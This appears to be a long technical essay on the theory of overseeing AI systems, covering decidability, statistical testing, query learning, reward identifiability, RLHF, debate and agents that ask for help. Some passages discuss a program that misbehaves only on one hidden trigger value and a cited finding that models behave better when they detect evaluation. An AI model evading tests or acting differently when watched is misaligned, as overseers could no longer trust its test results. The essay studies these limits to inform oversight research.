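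They also describe a less demanding design that puts the judge function in the running system. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a harmless default instead. This guarantees acceptable outputs without anyone having to predict what the network will do. A person can also be the judge, answering one query per output, as long as the system can hold back each output until the answer arrives. For the payment program, the question "will it ever send a payment that the lawyer would refuse?" becomes "does the lawyer approve this payment?", asked for each payment.

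A language model that always finishes its answer may still run forever inside a loop that feeds its answers back to it, as in most AI agents. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), proposes a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. It suggests allowing about 32 final states, so that a group of specialists can examine each one. Guaranteed stopping only makes the question of alignment decidable, and the paper acknowledges that a system that is certain to stop may still be misaligned.

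Even that requires a limit on the inputs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that receives a number n, runs some machine for n steps, and outputs 1 if the machine has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always finishes, but deciding whether it outputs 1 for some n is the halting problem again. Melo and colleagues' proposal avoids this because its inputs have a fixed length.

Gumbau Mezquita makes two objections to the proposal. One is based on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. So although we can check any given finite system, we can't in general certify a property for all finite systems at once. This is correct, but the lawyer needs a guarantee only for the computers that will actually run the program.

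The more serious objection is that a system that rewrites itself may turn into something nobody has checked. Let Φ(x) be the program that x becomes after one step of self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions on Φ and the safety property, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same safety status after modification. He infers that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

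That inference fails for the same reason as the broader claims. Suppose a safe program must answer every input and never output 7, and each self-modification adds 1 to all of the program's outputs. These choices meet the theorem's conditions. For example, a program that always outputs 6 is safe now and unsafe after the next modification. But a program that starts by always outputting 8 will then output 9, 10, 11 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet simple arithmetic proves that it will never output 7. The theorem does rule out a general test that would approve or reject any proposed self-modification, so developers need to restrict modifications to kinds they can reason about, or keep the judge function where the system can't alter it.

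Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to oversight by other AI systems, including debate, because an AI system strong enough to supervise a general one would also need a supervisor. This problem matters if the supervisor has to certify all future behaviour. A debate about whether one contract is acceptable requires much less, since it concerns a finite, existing piece of work. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is more careful on this point than the title suggests, noting that the hardness results describe the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

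### A time limit makes the question decidable, not cheap

Any limit on steps and inputs makes the payment question decidable, because there are finitely many cases to try, but there may still be too many to check in practice. If an agent can choose among 10 actions at each of 20 steps, it has 10^20 possible histories, even without counting the different ways the environment might respond. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,170 years.

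Sometimes we don't have to go through histories one by one. If the agent and its environment together have only 1,000 states, and the agent has 10 possible actions in each, it is enough to examine each of the 10,000 combinations of state and action once. Pérez-Acle used graph algorithms to classify all 2,744 possible three-state models in his set-up exactly. An agent that reads long messages has far too many states for this, since a memory of m bits allows 2^m states. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists know no fast method for problems this hard.

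Even a single run can be hard to check quickly. Pérez-Acle considers checkers that decide whether a program misbehaves within T steps. For each checker, he builds a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that finishes well before the limit is wrong about this program, so one that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the run itself. He tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the whole run was right about the program built against it, and the other seven were wrong at every limit. Checking that takes little compute is also impossible in general for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle. A faster checker can still be useful if it can answer "don't know".

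Nayebi is more optimistic about time limits. Proposition 5 describes a "decidable island", the set of agent-environment pairs for which the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero, where H grows at most polynomially. He claims that a randomised test can identify these pairs in polynomial time, with added noise to protect the privacy of user logs. The test runs the agent repeatedly, estimates how often it commits a violation, and reports "safe" if the estimate is below one quarter.

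The test doesn't establish what the proposition claims. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of a hundred has a probability of misbehaving above zero, but its estimate will be close to 0.01, and it will almost certainly pass. More runs don't solve the problem, because the probability can be arbitrarily small. An agent could, for example, fill in a school timetable by tossing coins and misbehave only if the timetable satisfies every constraint. Its probability of misbehaving would be exactly zero if and only if no valid timetable exists. A fast test for exactly zero would therefore solve timetabling and every other NP-complete problem quickly, which few computer scientists think possible. A time limit does ensure that runs end, so we can count how many contain a violation.

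### What 299 clean trials support

Suppose each run has a probability p of containing a violation, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the probability of 299 clean runs is

0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495,

which is just under 5%. It is even smaller if p is larger. So if testers fix the number of runs in advance and see no violation in 299 of them, they can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. With 298 runs, the figure is still slightly above 5%.

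The 95% means that the testing procedure would wrongly pass fewer than one in twenty agents with a violation rate of 1% or more. It isn't the probability that this particular agent is safe, which also depends on how common unsafe agents are.

Stricter targets need many more trials, roughly three divided by the target rate. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a violation. Testers who plan to tolerate one violation need 473 runs, rather than 299, to support the same 1% limit. If the lawyer has to judge each run and takes five minutes, 299 runs take about 25 hours. A rate just under 1% still allows almost 1,000 unapproved payments in 100,000 uses.

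All of this holds only for the distribution the testers drew their cases from. If they sampled last year's messages at random, the result applies to messages like last year's. It doesn't cover messages from someone trying to trick the program, or anything that happens after the point where each run was cut off. Also, 299 variations on one message are not independent trials.

A program can behave correctly on every tested input and still fail on another. Suppose it misbehaves only when a message contains one particular 64-bit number. The chance that 299 messages with random numbers include it is about 1.6 × 10^−17, but an attacker who knows the number can trigger the violation every time. Pérez-Acle proves that for any fixed, finite set of test inputs and number of steps, some program passes the tests but fails on another input or at a later step.

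Programs that nobody designed to evade a test are much easier to catch. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These programs were random sequences of simple instructions, so the figures don't apply to programs written by an AI system, least of all one that has learned what its tests look like. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If a system behaves better when it detects a test, its test runs and later runs come from different distributions, and more trials of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

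## Learning the overseer's standard from one kind of question

A series of trials without failures shows that a system rarely fails on cases like those tested. Developers usually also want the system to learn the overseer's standard, so that it can judge cases nobody has asked about. How many questions this takes, and whether any number is enough, depends on what the standard might be and what kind of question the system may ask.

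### Cases, rules and comparisons

Let K be the set of cases that the overseer finds acceptable, and let L be the set that a proposed rule describes. In a membership query, the overseer says whether a case x is in K. In an equivalence query, the overseer says whether L = K and, if not, gives a counterexample, which is a case in one set but not the other. In a comparison, the overseer says which of two cases is better.

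Angluin illustrates membership and equivalence queries with a program that has to learn when one poker hand beats another. In a membership query, the program presents two hands and asks whether the first wins. In an equivalence query, it might ask whether the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value. That rule is wrong, and one counterexample is a pair of twos, which loses to a pair of jacks.

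The number of membership queries depends heavily on how the possible standards are related. Suppose the lawyer approves payments up to some limit, a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,024. The system asks about a payment of €513. A yes means the limit is at least 513 and a no means it is at most 512, so either answer leaves 512 possible limits. Each further question halves that number, and after ten questions only one is left. Nine questions can't be enough, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 combinations.

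Now suppose the lawyer accepts exactly one of 1,024 payment references, which have no order or other structure. There are again 1,024 possible standards, but each answer of "no" rules out only one of them. This is Angluin's hidden-item problem, and finding the accepted reference can take 1,023 membership queries.

Equivalence queries don't help here if the system may only propose rules that could be right, such as "only reference 7 is acceptable". The lawyer can reply that reference 7 is unacceptable, which again rules out only one candidate. But if the system may propose any rule, it can propose that no reference is acceptable. The only possible counterexample is the reference it is looking for, so one query is enough.

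Angluin describes a general strategy of this kind for any finite list of N candidate standards. The system proposes a rule that accepts a case whenever more than half of the remaining candidates accept it. A counterexample then rules out at least half of those candidates, so log₂ N queries, rounded up, are always enough. In the reference example, though, the system asks fewer questions because the lawyer has to search 1,024 references for the one acceptable reference to answer the query.

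### Learning a rule about sequences

Many standards concern the order of events. A finite automaton is a simple machine for representing such standards. It has a fixed number of states and reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moving to a next state after each symbol. The state it ends in determines whether it accepts the sequence.

Angluin's L* algorithm learns automata from membership and equivalence queries. Two histories lead to the same state if no continuation makes one acceptable and the other not. L* therefore keeps a table with histories as rows and continuations as columns, and fills each entry by asking whether the history followed by the continuation is acceptable. It treats histories with identical rows as the same state until it finds a continuation that distinguishes them.

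Take the payment program from earlier, and suppose that each payment needs a new approval before it, and that repeating an approval has no further effect. Write a for an approval and p for a payment. The log ap is acceptable, but p and app are not. Once a log is unacceptable, nothing later repairs it. L* learns this standard as follows:

1. The system asks about the empty log, a and p. The lawyer accepts all but p. The system then asks about pa and pp, and the lawyer refuses both.
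2. The answers so far fit an automaton with two states, in which any payment makes the log unacceptable. The system proposes the rule "a log is acceptable if it contains no payment". The lawyer rejects this rule and returns the counterexample ap.
3. The empty log and a had looked alike, since both are acceptable. But adding p makes the empty log unacceptable and leaves a acceptable, so they must be different states. The system adds a column for the continuation p and asks about the missing entries.
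4. The table now has three different rows, which stand for "no approval waiting", "approval waiting" and "unacceptable". The system proposes this automaton and the lawyer confirms it.

This takes thirteen membership queries and two equivalence queries. Angluin proved that the algorithm learns every standard a finite automaton can express. It runs in time polynomial in the number of states n and the length of the longest counterexample. It needs at most n equivalence queries, because each counterexample reveals at least one new state.

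With membership queries alone, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of states. An automaton with n + 2 states can accept just one sequence of n binary symbols, and finding that sequence is the hidden-item problem again. For ten symbols, 12 states can therefore require 1,023 queries. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) cites a 1990 proof by Angluin that equivalence queries alone don't give a polynomial algorithm either. If the system doesn't know how many states to expect, no finite number of membership queries can identify the automaton, because some other automaton always agrees with every answer so far and differs on a longer sequence. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), which uses both kinds of query with AI agents, likewise notes that finitely many membership answers generally don't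 identify the target.

### Can a person answer an equivalence query?

Answering yes to an equivalence query means claiming that the proposed rule matches the standard in every possible case. The lawyer may be able to make that claim about a rule with three states, but not about a neural network with billions of parameters. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, point out that exact equivalence queries may be infeasible if the learner and teacher have no common way of representing the standard. This is usually so with a human overseer, whose standard isn't written down in a form that anyone could compare with the proposed rule.

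A no is more realistic than a yes, because the overseer needs to find only one case that the rule gets wrong. The system can also check that case with a membership query, but it has no comparable check for a yes.

Angluin's substitute is to draw cases at random and have the overseer judge each one. Any disagreement with the rule serves as a counterexample, and if there is none, the system accepts the rule. We can calculate the number of cases as we did for the 299 clean trials, with ε as the error rate to rule out. But since the system may test several rules, it has to divide its total permitted risk δ among them. It can allow δ/2 for the first rule, δ/4 for the second and so on, so the total never exceeds δ.

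With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the system needs 368 cases without a disagreement to accept its first rule and 437 to accept its second. Replacing two equivalence queries this way could take 805 judgements, or about 67 hours at five minutes each.

Sampling also supports only a weaker conclusion, that the system has probably found a rule that is approximately right for cases drawn in the same way. If all 1,024 references in the example are equally likely to come up, a system that guesses the wrong reference is wrong about only two of them, or 0.2% of cases. It meets the 1% target without having learned which reference is acceptable. Sampling is a reasonable substitute when errors matter in proportion to how often they occur, but not when the overseer cares about a single rare exception.

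### What a ranking leaves open

People often find it easier to compare two cases than to score one. But a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how to choose under uncertainty. Suppose the lawyer ranks winning a lawsuit above settling, and settling above losing. An AI system has to decide whether to settle or go to court, where the chances of winning and losing are even. If winning, settling and losing are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the lawyer, settling is better, because going to court is worth only 5 on average. If they are worth 10, 1 and 0, going to court is better. The ranking is the same in both cases, so asking the lawyer to rank the three outcomes again won't show which choice is better.

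Asking about the gamble itself does help. If the lawyer prefers settling to an even chance of winning or losing, B is worth more than 5. Questions about other odds can then halve the possible range each time, as with the payment limit. If the lawyer judges gambles by their average value, ten answers determine the value of B to within 1/1,024 of the distance between C and A.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave open. In their model, an AI system moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function R gives a number for each transition, and the system tries to maximise the expected total, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. They treat a data source as a function f that maps R to the data it would produce without any limit on quantity.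 If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. Let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions). The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Potential shaping changes the reward in a way that many data sources don't reveal. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a complete course of events, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. The total reward therefore shifts by the same amount for all courses of events with the same start, so their ranking doesn't change.

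| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined about the reward function |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of parts of a course of events | Rewards for transitions that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of events | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states; rewards for transitions the system can't reach |
| Choices between gambles over complete courses of events | As for noisy comparisons of complete courses, plus the overall scale |
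| Noiseless comparisons of complete courses of events | As for choices between gambles; in some tasks, also how far apart the outcomes are |
| The full policy of an expert who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

It may seem odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. The explanation is that Skalse and his co-authors assume a particular kind of noise, in which people choose outcome 2 over outcome 1 with probability

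e^(βG₂) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards and β measures how consistently people choose. Close calls therefore produce more disagreement. Suppose β = 1, and the lawyer prefers settling to losing 90% of the time and winning to settling 60% of the time. The formula then puts settling 2.2 above losing and winning 0.4 above settling. An even gamble between winning and losing is worth 1.3 on this scale, so the system should settle. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the method depends on people's errors really following this formula, and on enough repetitions to measure the frequencies.

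If developers use the learned reward function to find the best policy in the same environment, most of the ambiguity in the table does no harm. Noiseless comparisons are the exception because they only show how outcomes rank. A ranking is enough to choose the best action when every action has a certain outcome, but it may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain.

Using the reward function in a new environment is riskier. An expert's behaviour shows at most the average reward of an action. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 4 and 6 average 5, and so do rewards of −90 and 100. If the first outcome has a 90% probability in the new environment, the averages become 4.2 and −71. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned averages can take any value wherever the probabilities have changed. Noisy comparisons of parts of a course of events avoid this problem for transitions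 that can happen during training, but they give no information about transitions that become possible only later.

### Training on human preferences

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models, as two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to people's rankings of responses, then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher predicted reward. They commonly assume that the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula above with β = 1. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) notes that adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the formula's result, because the formula contains only their difference. This is harmless when a model chooses between responses to the same prompt.

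Trade-offs between prompts are a bigger problem. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that leaves the error but answers two other prompts slightly better. The correction is worth 100 and each small improvement 0.2, yet the second model wins two comparisons out of three. They prove that no training method that uses only rankings can always find the preferred model among those it could produce. This wouldn't matter if training could improve every answer independently, but in a training run they tracked on 100 test cases, 27% of the cases got worse by the training measure while the average improved.

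Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons why the frequency of people's choices may not reveal how much each improvement matters, though in principle it could. First, people will choose a response without an obvious spelling error almost every time, and also one without dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies don't distinguish the minor improvement from the major one. Second, preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses. The second reason is weaker, because a reward model can pool information from similar pairs.

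*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the problem persists even if developers can get any number of perfectly accurate comparisons. It models training as choosing which of m existing strategies a language model uses for which questions, when the model can't distinguish the questions well enough to find the best strategy for each. For every training method that uses only rankings, there is some goal for which the best achievable model is better than the one the method produces, by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. Bradley–Terry noise doesn't always help, because the factor can grow as fast as m if choice probabilities are proportional to the values themselves instead of their exponentials.

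These are worst-case results, and they don't show how much typical training loses. The paper also has a small experiment in which Gemini 2.0 Pro, as a stand-in for a human rater, compared two correct answers to each of 50 questions. One answer was direct, and the other backtracked to reconsider earlier steps. Gemini preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Backtracking can prevent errors on harder questions, so training on these preferences would discourage a useful habit. Human raters may judge differently.

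A few numerical scores can make up for much of what rankings leave out. Zhao and colleagues cite a method that keeps the loss within a constant factor using a number of scores that grows only as (log m)². Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The raters reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on rankings. This suggests the amounts contain consistent information, but it doesn't show that the amounts measure importance correctly, because the raters never paid.

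RLHF also has no equivalence query, because nobody asks a rater whether the reward model as a whole is right. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model can fit the collected comparisons well and still give the language model a poor training signal, because training favours responses whose reward is overestimated. Developers can partly address this by collecting new comparisons during training. If these include the language model's latest responses, they act as a search for counterexamples among the kinds of responses the reward model is currently scoring.

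Hsiung and colleagues show how much a real equivalence query would add. Their algorithm, REMAP, learns automata that sort sequences into ordered classes, such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal. Comparisons between sequences may show that there are two groups and which is better, but not whether they are "safe" and "risky" or "dangerous" and "fatal". Their equivalence queries settle this because each counterexample comes with its correct class, and REMAP finds the right automaton with a polynomial number of queries.

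### Learning from verdicts

A system can also learn from an overseer's verdicts on debates between two AI systems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on scalable oversight has mostly studied whether a judge can check an answer, and has largely ignored how a system learns to give the right one. Even if a winning argument exists for every correct answer, training may never find it.

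They have another reason for wanting learning to be central. Much of the theory assumes that AI systems can solve problems too hard for any fast computation. But according to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a conventional or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical device, so even a very capable AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of such problems. Its advantage over people is more likely to be what it has learned about the world, as with AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure. This is a good reason to study learning, but computing power still matters, since a calculation that is fast for a computer can be far too long for a person to check.

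In the model, the overseer is represented by a verifier v, which receives a case x and a fixed number of arguments, made alternately by a Proposer and a Responder, and returns a verdict of 0 or 1. The verifier validates a standard h if, for every case x, h(x) is the only verdict that the Proposer can force whatever the Responder argues. The debaters know only that v belongs to some class V. In each round, they receive a case, the Proposer predicts its label, and both argue. They then learn the verdict but never the correct label, h(x). A prediction is a mistake if it differs from h(x), even if it matches the verdict.

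Lechner and colleagues first consider debaters who cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. They prove that the smallest limit on mistakes that a strategy without randomness can guarantee equals a quantity they call the debate learning dimension of V. To calculate it, we draw a tree that branches for every prediction and debate the debaters might choose, with a verdict and a next case after each. For each path through the tree, we count the mistakes under whichever standard fits all the verdicts on that path and gives the highest count. The lowest count on any path is the depth of the tree, and the dimension is the greatest depth of any such tree. If the dimension is infinite, no strategy without randomness can guarantee a limit on mistakes. The guarantee also requires correct verdicts, and a few wrong ones can cause many more mistakes.

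Debaters who compete may do worse, depending on how we score them. The usual score counts lost verdicts. In the worst case, the Proposer is right every time and the Responder loses every round whatever it does, so a Responder who always concedes scores as well as any other.

Lechner and colleagues show the effect with a single case repeated every round. The Proposer can give one of two arguments. The strong one forces the correct verdict, while after the weak one, the verifier agrees with whatever the Responder says. The Proposer starts with a random label and argument, and changes them only after losing. With probability 1/4, it starts with the wrong label and the weak argument. If the Responder always concedes, the Proposer then wins every round with the wrong label, so the expected number of mistakes in T rounds is at least T/4. If the Responder always objects, the expected number is at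 most 1.5.

They therefore propose scoring the Responder by regret, which excludes rounds that no Responder could have won. The number of mistakes is at most the debaters' combined regret. The example is a stronger objection to the worst-case measure than to debate in practice, because a Responder trained to win actual debates would soon learn that objecting sometimes works.

Minimising regret doesn't remove the gap entirely. In another example, debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can make T/2 mistakes, while cooperating debaters make at most one. All but one of the correct labels are known from the start, but each new case has its own winning argument. A competing Proposer has to guess that argument, while a cooperating pair can ignore it.

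Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperating systems might be a promising and underexplored way to train AI. But their cooperating debaters already share the goal of predicting the correct labels. Designers set AI systems against each other because they can't assume the systems have that goal, and training can't directly reward systems for making fewer mistakes if nobody sees the correct labels.

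## Letting an acting agent decide when to ask

The learners described so far can make wrong predictions during training without doing lasting damage. But an AI system that sends payments, drives a car or assists in surgery can do lasting damage, because it can't undo some of its actions. It acts one step at a time and often has to decide for itself when a choice is worth an overseer's attention.

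### What the agent does and what to count

At each step, the agent observes a state (a description of its situation) and decides whether to ask. If it asks, the overseer shows which action they would take, and the agent normally takes it. If it doesn't ask, it picks an action itself. Either way, the action can affect which state comes next. Papers on this subject often call the overseer a mentor or an advisor.

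An agent that decides when to ask should keep both harm and the number of queries small. Researchers usually measure harm as regret, which is how much worse the agent does than a reference policy, often the overseer's own. A useful guarantee has to limit both quantities, because an agent could do no worse than the overseer by always asking, or take none of the overseer's time by never asking. The usual aim is for queries to become an ever smaller share of all steps. For example, an agent that asks √T times in T steps asks 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million.

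Some researchers assign a penalty to each query so that queries and errors can be counted together. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) bounds a single total that includes both bad decisions about which expert answers to request and the errors a system makes while learning to correct those answers.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a small example to show why the agent needs help. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a state, which Kosoy calls a trap, where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In another environment, a and b are swapped. The agent can't tell the two environments apart before it acts, so any rule it follows does badly in at least one of them. Most guarantees for learning agents assume that there are no traps or that the agent can start again after falling into one.

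### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that tries to avoid catastrophes, meaning irreparable mistakes. Let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y in situation x. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of the μ values over all steps. The agent never sees these values and learns only from the overseer's answers.

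Those answers are useful in new situations only if similar situations call for similar treatment. Plaut and his co-authors call this assumption local generalization. If π(x) is the overseer's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. In other words, copying the overseer's action from a situation close by adds only a little risk.

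Suppose the invoices handled by the payment program from earlier differ only in amount, from €0 to €1,000. The lawyer would pay invoices up to €600 and withhold payment on the rest, but the agent doesn't know this. If the agent has already asked about an invoice within €50 of the new one, it copies the lawyer's answer to the closest such invoice. Otherwise, it asks the lawyer.

| Invoice | Closest earlier query | What the agent does | What the lawyer would do |
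|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | None | Asks, then pays | Pay |
| €230 | €200 | Pays | Pay |
| €700 | €200 | Asks, then withholds | Withhold |
| €580 | €700 | Asks, then pays | Pay |
| €540 | €580 | Pays | Pay |
| €610 | €580 | Pays | Withhold |

Any two invoices the agent asks about are more than €50 apart, so it asks at most 20 times, however many invoices arrive. It gets the last invoice wrong, but local generalization limits how much this raises the risk of catastrophe. If L is 0.01 percentage points per euro, paying the €610 invoice adds at most 0.3 percentage points, and any decision the agent makes without asking adds at most 0.5.

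This isn't yet safe, because the agent would repeat the same mistake forever. If each €610 invoice carries a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 such invoices is about 95%. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm therefore also occasionally asks at random, and uses the answers to learn the overseer's rule. This learning makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations makes each mistake unlikely to be catastrophic.

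The learning half works only if the overseer's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues allow two versions of this condition. The first is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the cases can force on the best learner. This dimension is 10 for payment limits in whole euros from 1 to 1,024, and infinite if the limit can be any real number. The second is that the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the class contains every combination of answers. Payment limits have a VC dimension of 1, because no limit approves €700 but refuses €500. The second version also requires that no narrow range of situations comes up far more often than its size would suggest.

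Plaut and colleagues prove that without some such condition, any agent whose share of queries tends to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the overseer never would. Their construction divides the situations into sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries, with situations drawn evenly from the numbers between 0 and 1 and L = 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections. It guesses wrong in those about 450,000 times, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

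If the conditions hold, both the total added risk and the share of steps with queries tend to zero as the planned number of steps T grows, but they may do so very slowly. When n numbers describe a situation, the upper limit on the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving aside constants and logarithms. For a million steps, this gives 100,000 queries if n = 1 and about 720,000 if n = 10. The reason may be that a larger n allows more situations that are far apart. In the invoice example, with ten features instead of one, more than ten trillion invoices (20^10) can all be over 50 units from one another, and the agent might have to ask about each.

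*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to do their job well. Regret is now the reward the agent loses compared with the overseer starting from the same state, so falling into a trap counts against the agent at every later step. Average regret and the share of queries both tend to zero, and the exponent for queries improves to (2n+1)/(2n+2). With ten features, though, the formula still gives about 10^22 steps before the query rate falls to 10%. The formula gives an upper limit, and an agent that meets only a few kinds of situation may need far fewer queries.

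Local generalization can also fail. Plaut and colleagues discuss a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps once it is larger than 3 mm. The description of the situation then has to treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as dissimilar. In the example, the €600 limit is harmless as long as paying €610 is only slightly risky. If €600 were a legal maximum and exceeding it voided the contract, the agent could void it without asking.

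### Asking when the agent's hypotheses disagree

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves, and uses these rather than a measure of similarity to decide when to ask. From time to time, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current plausibility, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take that action here. If so, it delegates, meaning the advisor acts in its place.

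This works on the assumption that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has at least some small fixed probability of taking the best one. Any action the advisor sometimes takes is therefore safe. The agent can do much better than the advisor, since the advisor only needs to find the best action, say, one time in a hundred. An agent that always delegates gets only the advisor's results, and the advisor may be choosing safe actions at random.

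Let H be roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. Kosoy proves that total regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and that the number of delegations grows at most as H^(1/4), apart from a small probability of needing more. For H = 10,000, those powers are 1,000 and 10. But the constants are large. With 100 hypotheses, the regret limit includes a factor of 1,000, so it doesn't rule out the worst possible result until H is above 10^12.

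Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world-models, as long as the true one is on it. Their agent takes the most plausible models that together cover a share β (say 95%) of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It defers to a mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero.

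The safety result concerns events that have never happened. Suppose the payment program has never sent money abroad. One of its world-models matches reality except that rewards stop forever after the first foreign payment. This model fits every observation so far. If β is high enough to include it, a foreign payment has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The designers don't have to know that foreign payments are a problem, because there is a similar model for every event that a program of limited complexity can recognise.

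The probability that the agent never causes such an event for the first time is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the weight the agent initially gives to the model in which rewards stop. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models, and they give no bound on regret or the number of queries after a finite time.

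The agent can also make something happen that the mentor alone probably wouldn't. For example, suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails with a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever β is, so an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. The safety result permits this if the mentor makes the choice that brings the observer to 99% certainty, because the result covers only the action that completes an event.

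An imitator stays closer to the person's behaviour. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose one model predicts that the lawyer pays 70% of the time and withholds 30%, and another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator then pays with probability 60%, withholds with probability 30% and asks with probability 10%. As the plausible models converge, it asks less. An event that would be sufficiently unlikely if the demonstrator acted throughout also remains unlikely with the imitator.

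In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible demonstrator models, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. On most steps nobody needed a recommendation. When someone did, the imitator asked about 4% of the time.

### The Oversight Game

All these agents ask because their algorithm contains a rule for it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead considers an agent that learns whether asking is worthwhile. At every step, a fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action. The agent and the person then choose simultaneously, the agent between "play" and "ask" and the person between "trust" and "oversee". The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. The person can't override an agent that plays, because the game is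 meant to model settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible.

The main theorem applies to Markov potential games. In such a game, there is a shared function Φ such that whenever one player changes policy, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. It follows that

V_agent = Φ + U_agent, where U_agent depends only on the person's policy, and

V_person = Φ + U_person, where U_person depends only on the agent's policy.

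Overman and Bayati add the "ask-burden" assumption that U_person never falls when the agent switches from asking to playing in some state. They then prove (Theorem 1) that if this switch doesn't reduce the agent's value, it doesn't reduce the person's either. The switch leaves U_agent unchanged, so if the agent's value hasn't fallen, Φ can't have fallen. U_person can't have fallen either, by assumption, so the person's value, which is the sum of Φ and U_person, hasn't fallen.

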